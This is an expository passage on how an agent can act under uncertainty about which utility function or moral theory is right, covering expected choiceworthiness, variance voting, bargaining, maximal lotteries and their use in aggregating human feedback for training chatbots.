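The only errors that matter are how much the proxy overrates the policy the agent chooses and how much it underrates the familiar one. People may already know how much it underrates the familiar policy. They can investigate how much it overrates the agent's policy once the agent has proposed it, if the agent has to wait for approval and they can understand the proposal.

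The limit on the proxy's error has to hold only for policies that the agent can find and carry out. If the grid company lets its agent choose only among settings that engineers have tested, and the proxy is within 0.05 of the true value for each, the agent can maximise the proxy and its choice will have a true value within 0.1 of the best on the list. But the agent will never discover a better setting that the engineers haven't tested.

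## Candidate utility functions with no common scale

An agent may have no meaningful way to average its candidate utility functions, even if the list includes the right one and the agent gives each a sensible probability. Suppose it has *credence* 0.6 (the probability it gives a claim) in a function that scores act A at 1 and act B at 0, and credence 0.4 in a function that scores B at 1 and A at 0. The averages are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so the agent picks A. Doubling every number in the second function doesn't change the preferences it represents, because preferences fix a utility function only up to its zero point and unit. But it raises B's average to 0.8, so the agent picks B.

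Averaging two candidate utility functions requires an exchange rate between them, and neither set of preferences determines one. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) raises the same problem for machines that learn from rewards.

Most proposals for dealing with this come from philosophers who study *moral uncertainty*, the problem of how to act when you don't know which moral theory is right. Some of these philosophers look for a common scale, some impose one, and others use rules that don't need one.

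### Agreement between theories doesn't fix the rate

One might try to line up two theories' scales using a judgement they share. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, show how this can fail. Suppose a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years of life each. Utilitarianism adds up everyone's well-being, measured here, for simplicity, in years lived. Prioritarianism gives extra weight to people who have had less, here by taking the square root of each person's total before adding. On both theories, saving two people of the same age is exactly twice as good as saving one, so one could treat saving one of them as equally valuable on both.

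The shared judgement gives a different exchange rate between the two scales for each age the women might be. If they are 16, the drug is worth 9 to each of them on the utilitarian scale and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian scale, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units. If they are 64, the drug is worth 9 and √73 − √64 = 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian units.

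Some theories don't even have a scale. Kant ranked murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but MacAskill and colleagues doubt that the sizes of these gaps mean anything in his theory. For such theories they recommend the *Borda rule*, which scores an act by the number of acts a theory ranks below it minus the number ranked above it. The agent then averages each act's scores across theories, weighted by its credence in each theory.

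### Expected choiceworthiness

Where a common scale does exist, MacAskill and colleagues recommend maximising *expected choiceworthiness*. An act's choiceworthiness is how good the act is according to a given theory. The agent averages this value over theories, as it would average utility over states of the world.

Their main argument is that moral uncertainty is hard to separate from ordinary uncertainty. Suppose Sophie is sure it is wrong to eat an animal that counts as a person, but unsure whether chickens count. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different decision rules, she might have to work hard to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken.

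Averaging also allows compromise. Susan doesn't know whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters morally, and gives each possibility a credence of one half. One option is fine if their welfare doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does. Another is the reverse. The third is slightly wrong either way. Susan should take the third option even though she is certain it is wrong. Similarly, the household robot should bring hot chocolate even though it is nobody's favourite.

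The lack of a common scale is the main objection to the rule. Another is that a theory with very little credence can determine the decision if its stakes are high enough, which philosophers call *fanaticism*. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, imagine a woman who is almost sure that insects can't suffer. But about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, more than a billion for every person, so under the rule she devotes nearly all her time and money to them. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) criticises expected choiceworthiness for this and proposes alternatives. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are less sure that fanaticism is a flaw, since expected utility theory also lets tiny chances of enormous payoffs dominate. The lack of a common scale makes the worry worse, because choosing a large enough unit for any theory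 lets it determine the decision.

### Giving every function the same spread

An agent can impose a common scale on theories that lack one. The philosopher Ted Lockhart suggested treating the best act as equally good under every theory, and the worst act as equally bad. MacAskill and colleagues object that this favours theories that sort acts into just two groups. Suppose Sophie has 1% credence in a theory on which every lie is absolutely wrong, and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose worst case is forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. If she compares the theories over everything she might ever do, a single lie under the first counts as heavily as that worst case under the second. She therefore mustn't lie to a murderer to save her family, even if her credence in the first theory is only one in 100 million.

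They prefer *variance voting*, which rescales the functions so that their scores have equal variance and then maximises the average. This is meant to give functions with equal credence equal influence. A function that gives every act the same score has no influence on the choice, and any function's distance from the nearest such flat function is proportional to its standard deviation. Equal variances therefore put all the functions equally far from having no influence. In the opening example, the agent now picks A whatever the functions' original units.

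The result depends on which acts are on the list, as a case from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrates. Abdullah must choose which of four charity projects to fund. He gives equal credence to a utilitarianism that counts all animals and one that counts only humans.

| Project | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
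| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

If only the first three projects apply, the standard deviations are 4.1 and 4.5. Dividing each set of scores by its standard deviation and adding the results gives 5.7 for disease eradication, 4.9 for the leaflets and 4.7 for cash, so disease eradication wins. Adding the rat project, which Abdullah would never fund, raises the first standard deviation to 28.4 and so shrinks the gaps between the other projects on that scale. As a result, cash beats disease eradication by 2.45 to 2.42.

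Abdullah could avoid this by first leaving out any project that another one matches or beats on both scales, and then calculating the spread. A similar problem arises when one act can be counted as two, as when flicking a switch is divided into flicking it left and flicking it right. MacAskill and colleagues propose giving each act a weight, which is divided if the act is split. Someone must then choose the weights, just as the designer of a softmax policy must choose the base policy.

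Variance voting can also hide real differences in stakes. If the agent equalises variances within each decision, a trivial choice on one theory counts as much as a momentous choice on another. Equalising over every conceivable act would avoid this, but nobody could do the calculation. MacAskill and colleagues prefer equalising within each decision, though without much confidence.

### Following one theory, or striking a bargain

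In 2014, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended the simpler rule of following the theory with the highest credence. This rule avoids comparing one theory's units with another's, but its result depends on how the agent counts theories. Suppose Sophie has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival view, and then notices that her utilitarianism is really two slightly different theories, with 30% credence in each. The rival now has the most credence, so her decision changes even if both versions of utilitarianism recommend the same choice.

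Gustafsson and Torpman reply that two versions count as one theory if the agent is certain they will never disagree in a situation the agent actually faces. But few versions pass this test. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone with 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 forms of prioritarianism. All 98 recommend the same act, but the rule follows utilitarianism because no other single theory has as much credence. The rule also takes no account of stakes, so an agent following it would risk a grave wrong according to a theory with 49% credence to avoid a slight one according to a theory with 51%.

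Greaves and Cotton-Barratt borrow a rule from the economics of bargaining, and treat the theories as if they were parties negotiating a deal. With two theories, the agent picks the act or lottery a that maximises

(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂.

Here u₁(a) and u₂(a) are the expected utilities of a under the two theories, and p₁ and p₂ are the credences. The *disagreement point*, d₁ and d₂, is the utility each theory assigns to the outcome if negotiations fail. The rule needs no common scale because doubling u₂ and d₂ multiplies every possible result by the same factor, which can't change which one is highest.

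Bargaining can require a random choice, though. In the opening example, let both disagreement values be 0 and let the agent pick A with probability x. The product is x^0.6 × (1 − x)^0.4, which is highest at x = 0.6, so the agent should pick A 60% of the time and B 40%. This matches *random dictatorship*, the rule that draws one theory with probability equal to its credence and takes the act that theory ranks highest. But if there is a third act worth 0.7 on both scales, an agent using bargaining picks it with certainty as long as neither theory's credence is above 0.7.

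The disagreement point is the main weakness, because moral theories don't negotiate and nothing determines what would happen if they failed to agree. If d₂ is −1 instead of 0, the product becomes x^0.6 × (2 − x)^0.4, and the agent should now pick A every time.

Bargaining also treats a compromise and a gamble as equally good if they have the same expected utilities. A donor torn between fighting poverty and helping animals might want to split the money, and the bargaining rule can recommend this when averaging would give everything to one cause. But if the good done rises in proportion to the money, the rule rates tossing a weighted coin and giving everything to the winning cause just as highly. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would be just as happy with the coin. In 2019 they tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to expected choiceworthiness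 with an imposed scale. The 2024 version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, calls the comparison an open question.

### When the rankings form a cycle

Chance has a different role if the agent uses nothing but rankings. Suppose three utility functions are equally likely:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function 1 | A | B | C |
| Function 2 | B | C | A |
| Function 3 | C | A | B |

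A is better than B on functions 1 and 3, B is better than C on functions 1 and 2, and C is better than A on functions 2 and 3. Whichever act the agent chooses, another is better with probability 2/3. But a lottery that picks each act with probability 1/3 is as likely to do better than any one of them as to do worse. Compared with A, for example, the lottery ties when it picks A, and its other two picks cancel out because C is better than A with probability 2/3 and B is worse than A with probability 2/3.

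Let M(a, b) be the probability that act a is better than act b, minus the probability that b is better than a. A lottery π is a *maximal lottery* if

Σₐ π(a) M(a, b) ≥ 0 for every act b.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that maximal lotteries are the maximin strategies of a game in which two players each pick an act and one gains the margin M that the other loses. In the cycle above, that game is rock-paper-scissors. If one act beats every other head to head, the maximal lottery chooses it, so the rule randomises less often than random dictatorship.

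In a case from MacAskill and colleagues, Julia is a judge who is almost certain that a defendant is innocent, but a crowd will riot and kill several people if she acquits him today. She could also order a retrial. She has 35% credence in a theory that ranks conviction first, then retrial, then acquittal, 34% in one that ranks retrial first and conviction last, and 31% in one that ranks acquittal first and conviction last. Retrial beats conviction with probability 0.65 and acquittal with probability 0.69, so under the maximal lottery she always orders a retrial. She would convict 35% of the time under random dictatorship, and every time if she followed the likeliest theory.

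MacAskill and colleagues nonetheless reject rules that always choose such a head-to-head winner, because any fixed rule of this kind can respond perversely when the agent becomes more confident in a theory. In their example, a military commander is weighing five theories and choosing among four acts. When her credence in one theory rises from 1/16 to 1/4, a standard rule of this kind switches from that theory's second choice to its third.

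Randomising avoids the problem in this example. The maximal lottery changes as follows:

| Place in the theory's ranking | Probability at credence 1/16 | Probability at credence 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1/7 |
| Second | 3/7 | 2/7 |
| Third | 3/7 | 4/7 |
| Last | 1/7 | 0 |

The chance of getting one of the theory's top two acts stays at 3/7, the chance of its top-ranked act rises, and the chance of its lowest-ranked act falls to zero, so the change is an improvement by that theory's ranking. Lotteries have this advantage over fixed rules that use the same head-to-head comparisons.

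The benefit of the lottery to a single agent is less clear in the three-way cycle. Each act is equally likely to be the best, the middle or the worst, and so is the act the lottery picks. The lottery does better only in head-to-head comparisons, and only before the draw, as with Raiffa's coin. If it draws A, C is again better than A with probability 2/3. The lottery has a more obvious purpose if the three rankings belong to three people, because it gives each of them an equal chance of getting their favourite.

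### Lotteries for training chatbots

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually combines many people's preferences by fitting one reward to all their choices. Earlier work had shown that this amounts to using the Borda rule. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) propose replacing this method with one that aims for a maximal lottery.

Suppose two people rank red first, then green, then blue, while three people rank blue first, then red, then green. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, red gets 7, blue 6 and green 2. The usual method therefore learns to answer red, although a majority like blue best. If green is removed, it learns to answer blue. A maximal lottery gives blue in both cases.

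Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that an existing family of methods, Nash learning from human feedback, already aims for a maximal lottery if people who are indifferent choose at random. These methods train a model to give answers that people prefer to those of any rival model, so they need only comparisons between pairs of answers. The team tested one of these methods on a small language model with 2,048 artificial comparisons between the three colours. With the preferences of the five people above, it chose blue almost every time, while the usual method chose red. When the preferences formed a cycle, it chose each colour about a third of the time, while the usual method always chose the same arbitrary colour.

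The experiment confirms that the training finds the lottery it is meant to find in a tiny problem. It can't establish that blue is the better answer, because the comparisons don't record how strongly anyone feels. Red is everyone's first or second choice, and blue is the last choice of two people out of five. If those two strongly dislike blue and the other three hardly mind whether they get red or blue, red has the higher average utility.

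This limitation is also the best argument for the lottery. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* bounds how much total utility a maximal lottery can lose in the worst case when a designer has only anonymous comparisons, and describes the lottery as optimal in that sense. A designer who can find out how strongly people feel has less reason to accept a worst-case guarantee.

### Terrible acts and inconsistent plans

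A maximal lottery can land on an act that most of the candidate functions rate as terrible, even when another act is nearly ideal on all of them. Suppose three functions are equally likely and each runs from 0 to 100:

| Act | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 99 | 100 | 1 |
| C | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3, so the maximal lottery picks each of them with probability 1/3. It picks A as often as C, even though A scores 2 or less on two of the three functions and C is within two points of the best possible score on all three. Each function's own scale is enough to show that C is a good compromise, so the agent doesn't need an exchange rate between the functions. Variance voting picks C every time. Random dictatorship does no better than the maximal lottery, because it also picks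 A, B and C equally often.

An agent that draws afresh for each decision may also undo its own work. MacAskill and colleagues describe a man who is evenly split between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view, and whose rule lets him act on either. He could sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. Gustafsson and Torpman's version of the rule prevents this by requiring him to stay with the view he followed on Wednesday.

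Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with numbers. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help local homeless people. She gives equal credence to total utilitarianism, for which the donation matters far more, and common-sense morality, for which the killing does. Each cell lists the utilitarian score first:

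| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help the homeless | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If the decisions are treated separately, each has two options that the theories rank in opposite order, so Jenny should toss a fair coin for each under both bargaining and random dictatorship. The average is then 0 on both scales. A quarter of the time she kills someone and gives the money to the homeless, which is a bad result on both theories.

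Drawing one theory at random and following it for both decisions would rule out that combination, but the average would still be 0 on both scales. If Jenny considers the two decisions together, she can let two people die and spend the money on extinction risk, which guarantees 9 on both scales. Bargaining over the combined decision selects this plan if the disagreement point is −10 on both scales. A maximal lottery does not favour it, because it only ties in a head-to-head comparison with the plan each theory ranks highest.
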